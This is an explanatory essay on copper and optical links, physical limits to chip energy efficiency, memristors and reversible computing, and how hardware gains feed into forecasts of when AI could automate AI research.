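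Engineers keep finding ways to get more out of copper. Rubin doubles the bandwidth of each wire by sending signals in both directions at once. Nvidia's Kyber rack, planned for the Rubin Ultra generation, packs 144 GPUs close enough together for copper to connect them, but this density makes the racks hard to power, cool and manufacture. Alduino considers 144 processors close to copper's practical limit and expects groups of more than 256 to need optics.

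Nvidia's roadmap reflects the same view. Its Kyber NVL1152 system will use optical links to join eight racks of 144 GPUs each into one NVLink group of 1,152. It will support Feynman GPUs, which follow Rubin Ultra and are expected in 2028, according to press reports. The plan is compatible with Shainer's preference for copper, because no copper cable could span eight racks at these speeds. Chen (2026), in *Nvidia CPO roadmap positions TSMC COUPE for next AI infrastructure wave*, reports that bandwidth per rack is to rise from about 130 terabytes a second with Blackwell to more than 1,000 with Feynman.

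Patel and colleagues expect scale-up links to become the main market for CPO and see the current switches mostly as practice for it. They thought Nvidia would not be able to use CPO for Rubin Ultra in 2027 because suppliers could not deliver tens of millions of optical connections in time. The laser shortage could cause the same problem in 2028.

### A prototype with optics beside the processor

In October 2026 Nvidia showed a prototype that places the optical engines on the silicon interposer that carries the computing chips. In its current switches, the engines sit farther from the chips, on the package's organic substrate, a kind of small circuit board. The interposer's finer, shorter wires could raise the bandwidth per millimetre and lower the energy per bit.

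Nvidia also demonstrated a fibre with eight wavelengths of up to 32 gigabits a second each, or 256 gigabits in total. The Columbia design has the same speed per wavelength but eight times as many wavelengths. According to Photonics Online, both technologies are still in research and have no product date. Nikola Nedovic, an Nvidia researcher, said the remaining difficulties include heat and packaging.

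Even if this became a product, data would leave the processor as electrical signals and cross a short stretch of interposer before being converted to light. The processor's cores and caches would still communicate through metal wires, whereas HP's Corona was meant to connect its groups of cores with light.

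## Estimates of how much room chip efficiency has left

Forecasters have used physics to estimate how much more efficient computer chips can become. Epoch AI estimated in 2023 that ordinary digital chips could reach about 200 times the efficiency of Nvidia's H100. Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, estimated in 2025 that chips could improve by about six and a half orders of magnitude before they reach the Landauer limit, the minimum energy needed to erase a bit. Using the best chips of 2026 as the baseline would hardly change either figure. The two limits differ by a factor of about 25,000, mainly because a real circuit erases far more bits than Forethought counts and needs far more energy to erase each one reliably.

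### Epoch AI's model of transistors and wires

Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, add the energy of switching transistors to the energy of charging the wires between them:

E = E_transistor + E_interconnect

E_transistor = Q_S · N_T

E_interconnect = C_L · L · N · V²

Q_S is the energy lost when one transistor switches, and N_T is the number of transistors that switch per operation. N is the number of wires the operation charges, L is their average length, C_L is their capacitance per unit length, and V is the supply voltage. The model covers 4-bit operations.

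| Quantity | Range | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Energy per switch, Q_S | 3 × 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁸ J | earlier studies of the minimum |
| Switches N_T, and wires N, per operation | 30 to 3,000 | from a bare multiplier of 300 transistors, a tenth of them active, to one with tenfold overhead and all active |
| Capacitance, C_L | 0.2 to 2 pF per cm | from a tenfold improvement to today's value |
| Wire length, L | 12.5 to 190 nm | five times the spacing of future transistors |
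| Voltage, V | 0.1 to 0.6 V | from slightly below the best value in circuit studies to the industry roadmap's projection |

Ho and colleagues drew random values from these ranges many times, spreading them evenly on a logarithmic scale. The geometric mean of the results was 4.7 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule. They divided this by 16 to convert it to 16-bit operations, since multiplying numbers four times as long takes about 16 times the energy. That gives 2.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per joule, 207 times the H100's 1.4 × 10¹². The standard deviation is 0.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of five in each direction. In their summary, they estimate that energy efficiency could still improve by a factor of 50 to 1,000.

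With every parameter at the middle of its range, transistors and wires use about the same energy per operation, 0.052 and 0.055 femtojoules respectively. The estimate for wires is much less certain, because the energy per wire varies about 5,500-fold across the ranges, while the energy per switch varies 33-fold. In the pessimistic cases, nearly all the energy goes into wires.

Those cases include the industry's expectations. The 2022 roadmap projects 0.6 volts and a transistor spacing of 38 nanometres for 2037, with no fall in capacitance. With these values and 300 wires per operation, the wires alone take 4.1 femtojoules. The limit then drops to 1.5 × 10¹³ FLOP per joule at 16 bits, only 11 times the H100's efficiency. Most of the 200-fold room for improvement therefore depends on lower voltages, shorter wires or lower capacitance than the industry expects, or on simpler circuits. Because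 the formula squares the voltage, a cut from 0.6 to 0.2 volts reduces the energy by a factor of nine. Below about 0.2 volts, however, circuits become so slow that leakage cancels the saving.

### What memristors and light would change in this model

Ho and colleagues exclude memristors, optical links, analog circuits and reversible logic from their definition of a CMOS processor. Their limit covers arithmetic but not reading weights from memory. The wires in their model are at most 190 nanometres long, like those connecting neighbouring transistors in a multiplier. Optical links only start to use less energy than wires at about half a centimetre, more than 20,000 times that length, so they can't reduce either term in the model.

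Better memory and links would matter more as arithmetic became more efficient. Fetching a 16-bit weight from an H100's off-chip memory takes about 187 picojoules, as much as multiplying and adding with it for about 130 tokens at the chip's peak efficiency. If arithmetic reached Epoch's limit and memory stayed the same, the energy of one fetch would cover 27,000 tokens. For a single user, a 200-fold gain in arithmetic alone would save almost no energy. FLOP figures can also understate progress because they leave out memory and links. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, on an index that includes memory and links between chips, while 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

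A memristor crossbar replaces the multiplier as well as the memory, so it could also change the arithmetic terms, but so far it would make them worse than the digital limit. The cells in Trejo Pizzo's design use 20 femtojoules per operation, before any conversion, while Epoch's central limit for digital arithmetic at the same nominal 8-bit precision is 0.85 femtojoules. Crossbars have an advantage over today's GPUs because they avoid fetching weights, and smaller currents or shorter pulses could reduce their energy use. But their arithmetic would have to become more than twenty times as energy-efficient to match what Epoch thinks ordinary transistors could do.

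### Forethought's calculation

The physicist Rolf Landauer argued in 1961 that erasing a bit must release at least

E = kT ln 2

of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T the temperature. At room temperature this is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so a joule can pay for about 3 × 10²⁰ erasures. (Ho and colleagues give 4 × 10⁻²¹, which is kT without the ln 2. The slip doesn't affect their result, since they take the energy per switch from other studies.)

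Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), which its authors call a rough research note, converts this into operations. An 8-bit operation takes in two 8-bit numbers and puts out one, so it loses 8 bits of information. Forethought rounds this up to 10 erasures to allow for intermediate steps:

3 × 10²⁰ / 10 = 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per joule.

It puts chips of the time at 10¹³, which leaves room for a 3-million-fold improvement, or 6.5 orders of magnitude. For present technology, it uses Epoch's estimate of a 200-fold improvement, or about two orders of magnitude.

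The starting figure was too high for ordinary 8-bit arithmetic in March 2025. The H100 reaches 2.8 × 10¹² 8-bit operations per joule, not counting skipped zeros. Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell, has about the same 8-bit speed and power as Google's TPU v7, according to XPU.pub. heise's *Microsoft Azure* lists the TPU at 4.6 quadrillion operations per second and an estimated 1,000 watts, or 4.6 × 10¹² operations per joule. Blackwell reaches roughly 10¹³ only at 4 bits, or at 8 bits if skipped zeros are counted. Starting from 4.6 × 10¹² would have given 6.8 orders of magnitude of room for improvement instead of 6.5.

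### Both estimates with the chips of 2026

The table gives peak efficiency in trillions of operations per joule, excluding speedups from skipping zeros. Rubin's speeds come from Nvidia, and its power comes from Sharma's *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026). Maia 200's power is 750 watts, from Microsoft's *Maia 200*. The table in heise lists 880 watts, which would lower the chip's efficiency figures by 15 percent.

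| Chip | 16-bit | 8-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 (2022) | 1.4 | 2.8 | – |
| Google TPU v7 (2025) | 2.3 | 4.6 | – |
| Microsoft Maia 200 (2026) | 1.7 | 6.8 | 13.5 |
| Nvidia Rubin (2026) | 1.7–2.2 | 7.6–9.7 | 15–19 |
| Epoch's central limit | 290 | 1,200 | 4,700 |
| Room above the best chip | 130× | 120–150× | 240–310× |

Epoch's estimate of about two orders of magnitude still holds. The room for improvement is largest at 4 bits because real chips gain less speed from lower precision than Epoch's model assumes. Rubin is about 9 times as fast at 4 bits as at 16 bits, compared with 16 times in the model. Forethought's estimate also holds. Its starting figure of 10¹³ fits better now than when it was published, since Rubin comes close to it at 8 bits. That leaves room for 6.5 to 6.6 orders of magnitude of improvement.

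Energy efficiency at 16 bits has nearly stopped improving. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) listed a Meta chip at 2.1 × 10¹² FLOP per joule, and the best figure in the table is only about 10 percent higher. Designers have focused on shorter number formats instead. Google's TPU 8 may be an exception. ITPro's *Google Cloud announces eighth-generation TPUs, boasting AI training and inference leaps* reports that it doubles the previous chip's performance per watt. If that is true at 16 bits, the remaining room for improvement at that precision falls to a factor of about 65. But the new chip also adds 4-bit arithmetic, which could explain the doubling.

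### Why a working chip needs more than the Landauer energy

The Landauer limit does not include the energy needed to keep a bit reliable. A transistor holds a bit behind an energy barrier, and random heat motion carries the bit over a barrier of energy E with a probability of roughly e^(−E/kT). For a barrier at the Landauer limit, kT ln 2, that probability is one half, so the bit is no better than random.

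If a tenth of Rubin's 336 billion transistors switch 2 billion times a second, the chip would need barriers of about 63 kT, or 90 times the Landauer limit, to have only one such error a year. Accepting an error every second would lower this only to 46 kT. Neural networks tolerate some errors, but even one error per million switches requires barriers of 14 kT, or 20 times the limit, and the control circuits could not work with that many errors. Ho and colleagues similarly allow a factor of 10 to 100 for reliability.

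Forethought's count of ten erasures also leaves out most of the erasures in an ordinary multiplier. It covers only the information lost by the operation as a whole, but an ordinary circuit also discards intermediate results throughout the calculation. Epoch's central value is 300 switches for a 4-bit operation, which suggests about 1,200 at 8 bits. The next table starts from Forethought's limit and adds these energy requirements one at a time.

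| Assumption, for 8-bit operations | FLOP per joule | Orders of magnitude above 10¹³ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 erasures at the Landauer limit | 3 × 10¹⁹ | 6.5 |
| 1,200 switches at the Landauer limit | 3 × 10¹⁷ | 4.5 |
| 1,200 switches at Epoch's central energy, 60 times the limit | 5 × 10¹⁵ | 2.7 |
| Epoch's full model, with wires and random sampling | 1.2 × 10¹⁵ | 2.1 |

More than four of Forethought's 6.5 orders of magnitude are therefore unavailable to any chip that computes the way present chips do. Forethought describes its figure as a limit for non-reversible computing, but a circuit could use as few as ten erasures per operation only if nearly all of its internal steps were reversible.

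### Reversible computing

The Landauer limit applies only to erasing information. A reversible circuit keeps enough information to run each step backwards, so in principle it has no minimum energy per operation. Forethought notes that reversible computing could therefore improve efficiency by more than 6.5 orders of magnitude.

Thornton (2026), in *RENESIS*, explains how such a circuit saves energy. An ordinary chip connects a wire abruptly to the full supply voltage, which wastes ½CV² as heat however good the transistor is. An adiabatic circuit raises the supply voltage gradually over a time T. The loss is then

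E = (RC/T) · CV²,

where R is the resistance the charge passes through. If T is 100 times RC, the loss is a fiftieth of ½CV². Afterwards the charge flows back into the supply for the next operation. This works only if the circuit still has the information it needs to steer the charge back. If a gate erases a bit, the circuit loses the full switching energy, about a million times the Landauer limit. Reversible logic could therefore save energy long before chips get anywhere near that limit.

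The main drawback is that halving the energy loss doubles the time a computation takes, and if the circuit runs too slowly, leakage cancels the savings. Most designs also need about twice as many transistors and a power supply whose voltage rises and falls in several phases. Thornton expects reversible circuits to suit repetitive arithmetic, including parts of AI accelerators, rather than general-purpose processors. But electricity is only a small part of a GPU's cost, so running chips at a tenth of their speed to save energy would require ten times as many chips for the same work and cost far more in total.

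Experiments with reversible logic are at an early stage. In *Kinetic Inductors Enable Reversible Logic* (2026), Erik DeBenedictis, who listed reversible gates in his 2014 forecast, examines why they failed to spread. He counts about a dozen programmes that built adiabatic test chips, none of which led to anything commercially useful. He blames the inductors that store the recovered energy, because they lose too much of it. He proposes superconducting inductors instead, which must be kept cold, and converting a chip like Nvidia's B200 would take hundreds of layers of them.

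The London start-up Vaire has put the energy-recycling power supply on the chip, as Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy* describes. Its test chip, Ice River, cuts energy use by around 30 percent, according to TechRadar's *'More like a pendulum than a hammer'*. Vaire nevertheless believes that all computation will be reversible in 15 years.

Claims of operation near the Landauer limit usually involve extreme cold. In September 2026 physicists at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem estimated that a superconducting memory bit could operate at five times the limit when cooled to 4.2 kelvin. TechRadar's *'Remarkably close to the minimum permitted by physics'* points out that the estimate relies on simulations and ignores refrigeration. The limit is 71 times lower at that temperature than at room temperature, but even a perfect refrigerator would use enough energy to cancel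 the whole saving.

### Will new devices carry progress down to the limit?

Some forum writers infer from Forethought's figures that chips will keep improving until they reach the Landauer limit. They argue that each technology improves along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first, then fast, then slowly again, and that memristors and other new devices will start new curves when transistors can't improve much further. History gives this some support. Katti and colleagues estimate that energy per computation has fallen by more than 12 orders of magnitude since the 1940s, and that fall took several generations of devices.

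But the limit shows only that physics doesn't rule out the remaining 6.5 orders of magnitude. Sharma reports it "only as a logical ceiling, not as a target", and *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) calls such limits "conceptual yardsticks far beyond current hardware". Inferring that chips could improve that much requires a device that could reach the limit, and the memristor is a poor candidate. It computes by passing current through a resistance, which turns electrical energy into heat. Trejo Pizzo's cells would use about 600,000 times as much energy per operation as Forethought's limit.

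Rival devices also have a discouraging record. *Semiconductors will see an end of history (eventually)*, a blog post, argues that the chip industry has already used up many S-curves, and that no unconventional kind of computing has overtaken ordinary chips despite many attempts. It puts the end of progress perhaps 30 years away. A reader objected that this reasoning would rule out any breakthrough. The objection is fair in general, but memristors have had nearly two decades of industrial research since HP's announcement.

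Predictions that progress is about to stop have a bad record too. In the early 2000s, the industry's roadmap projected that leakage would dominate processors' power use by the end of the decade. Manufacturers then adopted transistors with a raised, fin-shaped channel, which leak far less, and a 2014 study put leakage below 2 percent of a processor's energy. Katti and colleagues still cite a floor of about 100 femtojoules per operation for CMOS, although Rubin already uses 50 to 65 femtojoules at 4 bits and an experimental SRAM chip uses 16 at 8 bits.

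A forecast of a limit can also be right but matter little for AI. Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* forecasts that GPUs will level off between 2027 and 2035 at 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ 32-bit operations per second, not counting matrix units. Rubin has just entered that range, at 1.3 × 10¹⁴. But AI developers care about its matrix units, which perform 270 times as many operations per second at 4 bits.

These failed predictions are a good reason to expect more progress than the roadmaps show, but they are weak evidence that memristors will provide it, because each time engineers got around the obstacle within CMOS, using better transistors, lower-precision numbers or more specialised circuits. Epoch's central estimate of the limit leaves room for about 15 more years of such gains if efficiency keeps rising by 40 percent a year. Reaching Forethought's limit at the same rate would take about 45 years,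 and the last 30 would require devices or reversible circuits that nobody has yet made to work at scale.

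## How hardware gains enter forecasts of AI capability

Many forecasts of AI capability estimate how much computation developers can afford each year and when that will be enough to train an AI of a given ability. At the growth rates of 2020 to 2025, a device that suddenly made computing a hundred times cheaper would bring the forecast date forward by about two years. Realistic gains from memristors and optical links across a whole data centre would bring it forward by between a few days and about three months, or not at all if the devices come into use after that date.

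### From dollars to capability

The basic calculation has three factors:

effective compute = spending × FLOP per dollar × software efficiency

FLOP per dollar here means the total number of operations a dollar buys, not speed per dollar of hardware. Software efficiency is the computation a program from the base year needed for a given result, divided by the computation a newer program needs. Suppose a developer spends twice as much, gets 1.4 times as many FLOP per dollar, and has software that needs a third of the computation. Effective compute is then 2 × 1.4 × 3 = 8.4 times as large.

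Actual growth has been slightly faster. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reports figures that John Crox took from Epoch AI's data in 2025. Physical computation for training grew 3.6-fold a year and software efficiency 3.0-fold, so effective compute grew 10.7-fold. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects similar estimates of software progress, roughly three- to fourfold a year.

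Cheaper hardware provides only a small part of this growth. A 10.7-fold increase is 3.4 doublings. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that FLOP per dollar at a fixed precision of 16 bits grows by about 37 percent a year, which is less than half a doubling. Software provides 1.6 doublings, and higher spending and longer training runs provide the rest. *My picture of the present in AI* gives software an even larger role, perhaps 60 to 80 percent of all AI progress.

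The last step, from effective compute to capability, is the least certain. Early forecasters asked when a computer would match the brain. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted in 1988 that AI as versatile as a person would arrive in 2010, and in 1999 he moved the date to 2040. Newer models use measurements of AI systems. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) explain that they first estimated the effective compute needed to automate programming from the length of the tasks that AI can complete. They found this method weak because nobody knows what task length would be enough, so they now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers.

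Better memory and links enter the calculation only indirectly, by raising utilisation, the share of a chip's peak speed that real programs reach. Forecasters multiply utilisation by FLOP per dollar, which counts the operations a chip could perform at its peak. They commonly assume utilisation of about a third for training, so eliminating all delays from memory and links could at most triple the computation available for training. The gain could be larger for running models, where utilisation may be nearer 10 percent.

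### Cotra's price trend

The best-known forecast of this kind is by Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy. Cotra announced it in 2020 in *Draft report on AI timelines*, warning that the numbers were "very much in flux". Cotra took the human brain as proof that general intelligence is possible and used it to estimate how much computation general AI would need. Epoch AI counts six interpretations in the forecast of how much computation had "trained" the brain, the largest of which includes all the brains in the history of evolution. A weighted average of the six gave a median date of about 2050.

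Cotra assumed that FLOP per dollar would double every 2.5 years and level off after a millionfold gain by 2100. *Transformative AI and Compute* (2021) breaks down how the first 20 years could bring a 144-fold gain:

| Source of the gain | Factor |
|---|---|
| More efficient transistors | 3 |
| Chips designed for deep learning, with shorter numbers and better links | 6 |
| Research costs spread over more years as chips improve more slowly | 2 |
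| Purchase prices spread over more years of use | 2 |
| Mass production, specialisation and optimisation | 2 |

This list includes no memristors or other new devices, though optical links could contribute to the second factor. The last three factors don't depend on better technology, so manufacturers could still make chips cheaper even if chips stopped improving.

The rest of the millionfold gain seems to require new devices, although Cotra's trend doesn't include any specific ones. Electricity made up $2,000 of the processor's $27,000 lifetime cost in the earlier example. If chips became free and their energy efficiency rose 200-fold, to Epoch's central estimate of the limit for ordinary digital chips, the same $27,000 would buy about 2,700 times as much computation. A larger gain would need cheaper electricity or a technology that can exceed that limit.

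The blogger Nostalgebraist objected that Cotra's whole model amounted to assuming that Moore's law continues. If computing becomes cheap enough, even a method as wasteful as simulating evolution becomes affordable. Astral Codex Ten replies that Moore's law hardly mattered, because general AI now seems likely to arrive before the law breaks down. Cotra's forecasts of prices and spending were also close to what happened. The large error was in software, which improved by 200 percent a year when Cotra had expected about 30 percent. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, made a criticism that also applies to hardware. Cotra used a single fixed rate for the fall in prices, so the model could not include the chance that a new technology would change the rate.

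### Hardware research in Davidson's model

Tom Davidson published an extended version of Cotra's forecast in 2023. His report, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, explains that hardware in Cotra's forecast improves at a steady exponential rate whatever else happens. In Davidson's model, the rate depends on how much research goes into hardware, and AI can do some of that research. Better chips allow larger training runs, which produce AI that can take over more of the research needed to improve chips further. With this feedback, the median date moved from 2053 to 2043. When Crox put Epoch's growth rates into the model, the date became 2030.

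The research term in Davidson's model covers gains from research in general, including new devices. If memristors came to work, a forecaster who added their gains separately would count them twice.

Davidson also considers how many AIs the world can run once it has trained one. In the full *Takeoff speeds report*, AI can fully automate a task only if there is enough computation to replace all the people who do it. The report's rough estimate is that a brain's worth of computation cost $10 an hour, since an Nvidia A100 rented for $1 an hour and performed about 10¹⁴ operations per second, and a common estimate for the brain is 10¹⁵. A chip ten times cheaper per operation would lower that to $1. Hardware gains could therefore matter a great deal once such an AI exists, even if they hardly changed when developers trained it.

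### The chips in the AI Futures Project's forecast

The AI Futures Project is a non-profit that became known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research. Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, estimated the computation available for that scenario. He expected the leading company's computing capacity to grow 3.4-fold a year:

1.35 (speed per area of silicon) × 1.65 (area of silicon produced) × 1.5 (the company's share) ≈ 3.4

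The first factor continues a trend measured by Epoch AI. Dean checked it against Nvidia's plans and expected the Rubin GPU to perform 6 quadrillion 16-bit operations per second. The chip performs 4 quadrillion, so the forecast was 1.5 times the actual figure, even though the chip was less than two years from production.

Dean leaves out memristors, and the chips he lists for 2027 keep their data in HBM or SRAM. He doesn't list optical links separately either, but one of his estimates depends on fast links between chips, optical or otherwise. He calculates that a thousand specialised chips could run 440,000 copies of a very large model at 45 tokens per second each. If ten chips worked together on each instance of the model, they could run 1,000 copies at 1,350 tokens per second, "assuming sufficient interconnect".

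In November 2026 the group moved its forecast dates much earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They define it roughly as AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the best human researchers without AI. Their main evidence is a report by METR, a non-profit that measures AI abilities. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in earlier years, and that AI caused perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration.

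This change came from faster research, not from a new view of hardware. Some of the group's new estimates extrapolate the quality of AI's research judgement, the help researchers say they get from AI, or the share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated. Chips affect these estimates only through their contribution to past progress, though the group's full model does include effective compute.

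### What a gain is worth in years

Let E₀ be today's effective compute and g the factor by which it grows each year. After t years it is E₀ · gᵗ. If a certain capability needs R, developers reach it after

t = log(R / E₀) / log g

years. A one-off hardware gain G multiplies effective compute at every later date, so they need only

t′ = log(R / (G · E₀)) / log g.

The difference is

t − t′ = log G / log g.

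R cancels out, so we can work out how far a gain shifts the date without knowing how much computation general AI requires.

| One-off gain in FLOP per dollar | g = 2 | g = 4 | g = 10.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100× | 6.6 years | 3.3 years | 1.9 years |
| 10× | 3.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.0 years |
| 3× | 1.6 years | 0.8 years | 5.6 months |
| 1.5× | 7 months | 3.5 months | 2 months |

The last column uses the growth rate that Crox took from Epoch's data. The middle column's g = 4 is illustrative, but it is close to the growth that would remain if spending and training run length stopped rising while chips and software improved as before (1.37 × 3.0 = 4.1).

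The faster everything else improves, the fewer years of progress a given hardware gain represents. If METR is right that progress at Anthropic is now twice as fast as it used to be, the figures in the last column halve for that company, and a hundredfold gain represents about one year of progress.

The software error in the older forecasts had a much larger effect than a hardware gain could have. Crox's corrected growth rates moved the date in Davidson's model by 13 years, mostly because of software. A one-off hardware gain would have to be about 17 million-fold to move the date that far if effective compute grew 3.6-fold a year, as Cotra and Davidson had expected. New evidence about AI also moves forecasts a lot. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that within three months its most bullish member had moved his date for automated programming from late 2029 to mid-2028.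 A hardware gain of 20 to 35 times would move the date as far if effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year.

### Electricity, prices and double counting

The formula uses the gain in FLOP per dollar, but most claims about memristors and optical links are about energy. For the $27,000 processor in the example, a hundredfold gain in energy efficiency lowered the total cost by 7 percent. That raises FLOP per dollar by a factor of 1.08, which equals 12 days of growth at 10.7-fold per year.

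Energy savings are worth more where electricity is scarce. The leading developers still get most of their growth in computing capacity from additional power. Epoch AI expects the power available to OpenAI and Anthropic to grow 2.5- to 3-fold in 2026 and their computing capacity about fourfold. If the power supply stopped growing, every further gain would have to come from efficiency. Co-packaged optics, which saves 2 to 4 percent of a cluster's power, would then be worth three to six days of AI progress. Memristor processors three to four times as efficient as GPUs would make the whole data centre 1.7 to 1.8 times as efficient, which would be worth about three months, though the owner would still have to buy the extra chips that the saved power could run.

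Buyers may not get the full gain through lower prices either, because the seller can keep some or all of it as a higher margin, as with Nvidia's co-packaged optics. Davidson's report adds that if AI becomes very profitable, demand for chips could raise prices again until production catches up.

A forecaster can also count the same gain twice. Computations per dollar rose about tenfold every five years between 1940 and 2014, according to data on AI Impacts. During that time computers went from relays and vacuum tubes to transistors and then to chips, so the trend already includes several changes of technology. A forecaster who extends the trend assumes that further improvements will sustain it. If memristors provided those improvements, only the part of their gain above the trend would add to the forecast.

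Suppose memristors make computing ten times cheaper over five years, and chips would otherwise have stopped improving. A forecast that assumes 35 percent annual improvement already includes a 4.5-fold gain by then, so memristors add only a factor of 2.2. That is worth four months, compared with a year for the full factor of ten. If the tenfold gain took nearly eight years, memristors would add nothing, because the forecast would already include all of it. The full factor of ten would count only if ordinary chips also kept improving at their old rate.

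### From prototype to installed chips

A new device first has to get from the laboratory to the factory. Intel and Micron needed four years from the announcement of 3D XPoint to the first memory modules. The first large cluster with Nvidia's optical switches came 20 months after the switches were announced, but eleven years after researchers had connected a processor to its memory by light. HP's memristor is 18 years old, and nobody sells it as main memory for servers.

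Even when a factory is ready, production starts small and older chips stay in use. Dean expects the world's AI computing capacity to grow 2.25-fold a year. In a hypothetical example with invented shares, a chip with ten times the performance for the same price takes a growing share of spending on new chips.

| Year of production | Share of spending on new chips | Gain in total installed capacity |
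|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1.25× |
| 2 | 20% | 2.1× |
| 3 | 50% | 4.0× |
| 4 | 100% | 7.3× |

The slow start of production causes most of the delay. Old chips contribute less, because the stock grows so quickly that most of it is always new. A company that bought the first chips for one large training run could benefit sooner, but the number of AIs the world can run depends on the whole stock.

A hardware gain also cannot move the date of a capability to before the device exists. If developers would reach some capability in 2031 without the gain, and a hundredfold gain arrives at the start of 2030, the formula gives a shift of 1.9 years, but the date can move by at most the time between the gain's arrival and the original date.

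### AI that designs chips

AI could shorten these delays by doing some of the engineering. Dean expects leading companies to automate the design of specialised chips in 2027, but in his forecast this at first raises the average new chip of that year only from 2.2 to 2.4 times the H100's speed per area of silicon. If prices improved in proportion, that would be worth about two weeks. He thinks companies will use most of their automated researchers elsewhere, and that each further improvement in chips is harder to find.

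They have good reason to put software first. Suppose developers would reach a capability in three years at 10.7-fold growth. If AI doubled the pace of improvement in FLOP per dollar, from 35 percent a year to 82 percent, they would reach it four months earlier. If AI instead doubled the pace of software progress, from 3-fold to 9-fold a year, they would reach it eleven months earlier. Developers can also use better software within days, whereas they have to wait for a factory to make a new chip.

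Memristor research would be hard to automate, because researchers learn how much devices vary and how fast they wear out by making and testing wafers. AI could propose materials, simulate them and design circuits that tolerate their faults, but each round of tests would still take time in a factory. Dean is more optimistic about new hardware in general. In his scenario, inventions from the second half of 2027 are in wide use during 2028, far sooner than any of the devices described above. Factories would have to change as quickly as the research does for that to happen.

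### How data movement limits training runs

Faster chips don't speed up a training run if they spend the time saved waiting for each other. In a common training method, many groups of GPUs each hold a copy of the model. Each group processes a different part of a batch of text and computes how the weights should change. The groups then exchange these changes to keep all copies identical before starting the next batch.

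Training takes about 6 FLOP per weight for each token. To combine its changes with those of the others, a group sends about 4 bytes per weight, however many tokens it has processed. Let b be the number of tokens per group, F the speed of one GPU, and W the bytes per second that each GPU can send to other groups. The exchange takes no longer than the arithmetic if

6b / F ≥ 4 / W, or b ≥ F / (1.5 · W).

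Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra performs 2.5 quadrillion 16-bit operations per second and sends 0.1 terabytes per second to other groups, so each group needs at least 17,000 tokens from each batch. A batch of 60 million tokens, a realistic size for a large model, is enough for 3,600 groups of 72 GPUs, or about 260,000 GPUs. Developers could use larger batches, but beyond a certain size, the extra text in each batch does little to improve the model.

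The total speed of all the GPUs is then at most

1.5 · B · W · m,

where B is the number of tokens in the batch and m the number of GPUs in a group. The speed of a single GPU has cancelled out. Once a training run reaches this limit, chips with faster arithmetic don't help, whether they use memristors or transistors. Only larger batches, faster links or larger groups do.

With the numbers above, the limit is 6.5 × 10²⁰ operations per second, or 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP in three months. Ege Erdil and David Schneider-Joseph reached a similar figure in 2024 with a much more detailed model. They estimated that data movement would start to leave chips idle in three-month runs above about 10²⁸ FLOP. Dean's scenario has a run about twice that size, 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, ending in March 2027.

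Optical links can raise this limit. Nvidia plans groups of 1,152 GPUs, 16 times as large as today's, which only optical links can connect. If a model could use all the GPUs in such a group equally well, the limit would rise 16-fold, enough for another 2.2 years of growth in physical computation at 3.6-fold a year. In a forecast, this would keep the growth rate g from falling, rather than add a one-off gain. Optical links do less to reduce delay, because a signal takes about 5 nanoseconds per metre in fibre and nearly as long in copper. A very large run also has steps that have to wait for one another.

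Developers may need such huge single runs less than they used to. Dean expects more than 90 percent of training computation in late 2027 to go into post-training, in which a model improves by practising tasks. Much of that work is generating answers, which separate groups of GPUs can do without constantly exchanging data.

### Whether new devices can arrive in time

If Lifland and colleagues are right about 2027, new devices will come too late to affect when AI automates AI research. TetraMem sent its 12-nanometre memristor chip to the factory only in October 2026, and Nvidia's optical links between GPUs in different racks are due around 2028. A somewhat slower forecast would make little difference. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, puts the chance of an AI that can automate AI research in 2027 at a little under 50 percent. He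 would be surprised if developers had nothing close to it by the end of 2028.

The evidence for these dates is hard to check. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, and that the company then redacted the most important data from their report. One sceptic wrote that the report "is missing too much". METR would not be surprised by a true acceleration anywhere between 1.3-fold and 3-fold.

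Erdil, who also co-wrote Epoch's study of chip limits, expects a much longer wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published in November 2026, he gave 2040 as the median date for full automation. That leaves about 14 years, enough time for a device that works in the laboratory today to go into production and replace most older chips.

A hardware gain would also save more time in Erdil's scenario, because effective compute could not keep growing tenfold a year until 2040. OpenAI planned to spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, three times as much as the year before. If its spending kept tripling, it would pass 1 percent of US economic output in 2028, the share that Cotra thought a developer might eventually spend on a training run. Growth in chip production will probably slow too. Dean expects it to fall from 65 to about 25 percent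 a year after 2027, when AI chips will take up much of the capacity of the most advanced factories. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* names a shortage of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest chips as the main bottleneck. Manufacturers have so far made memristor chips and optical parts with older processes that don't need these machines, so these parts could add computing capacity when the shortage prevents manufacturers from making more ordinary processors.

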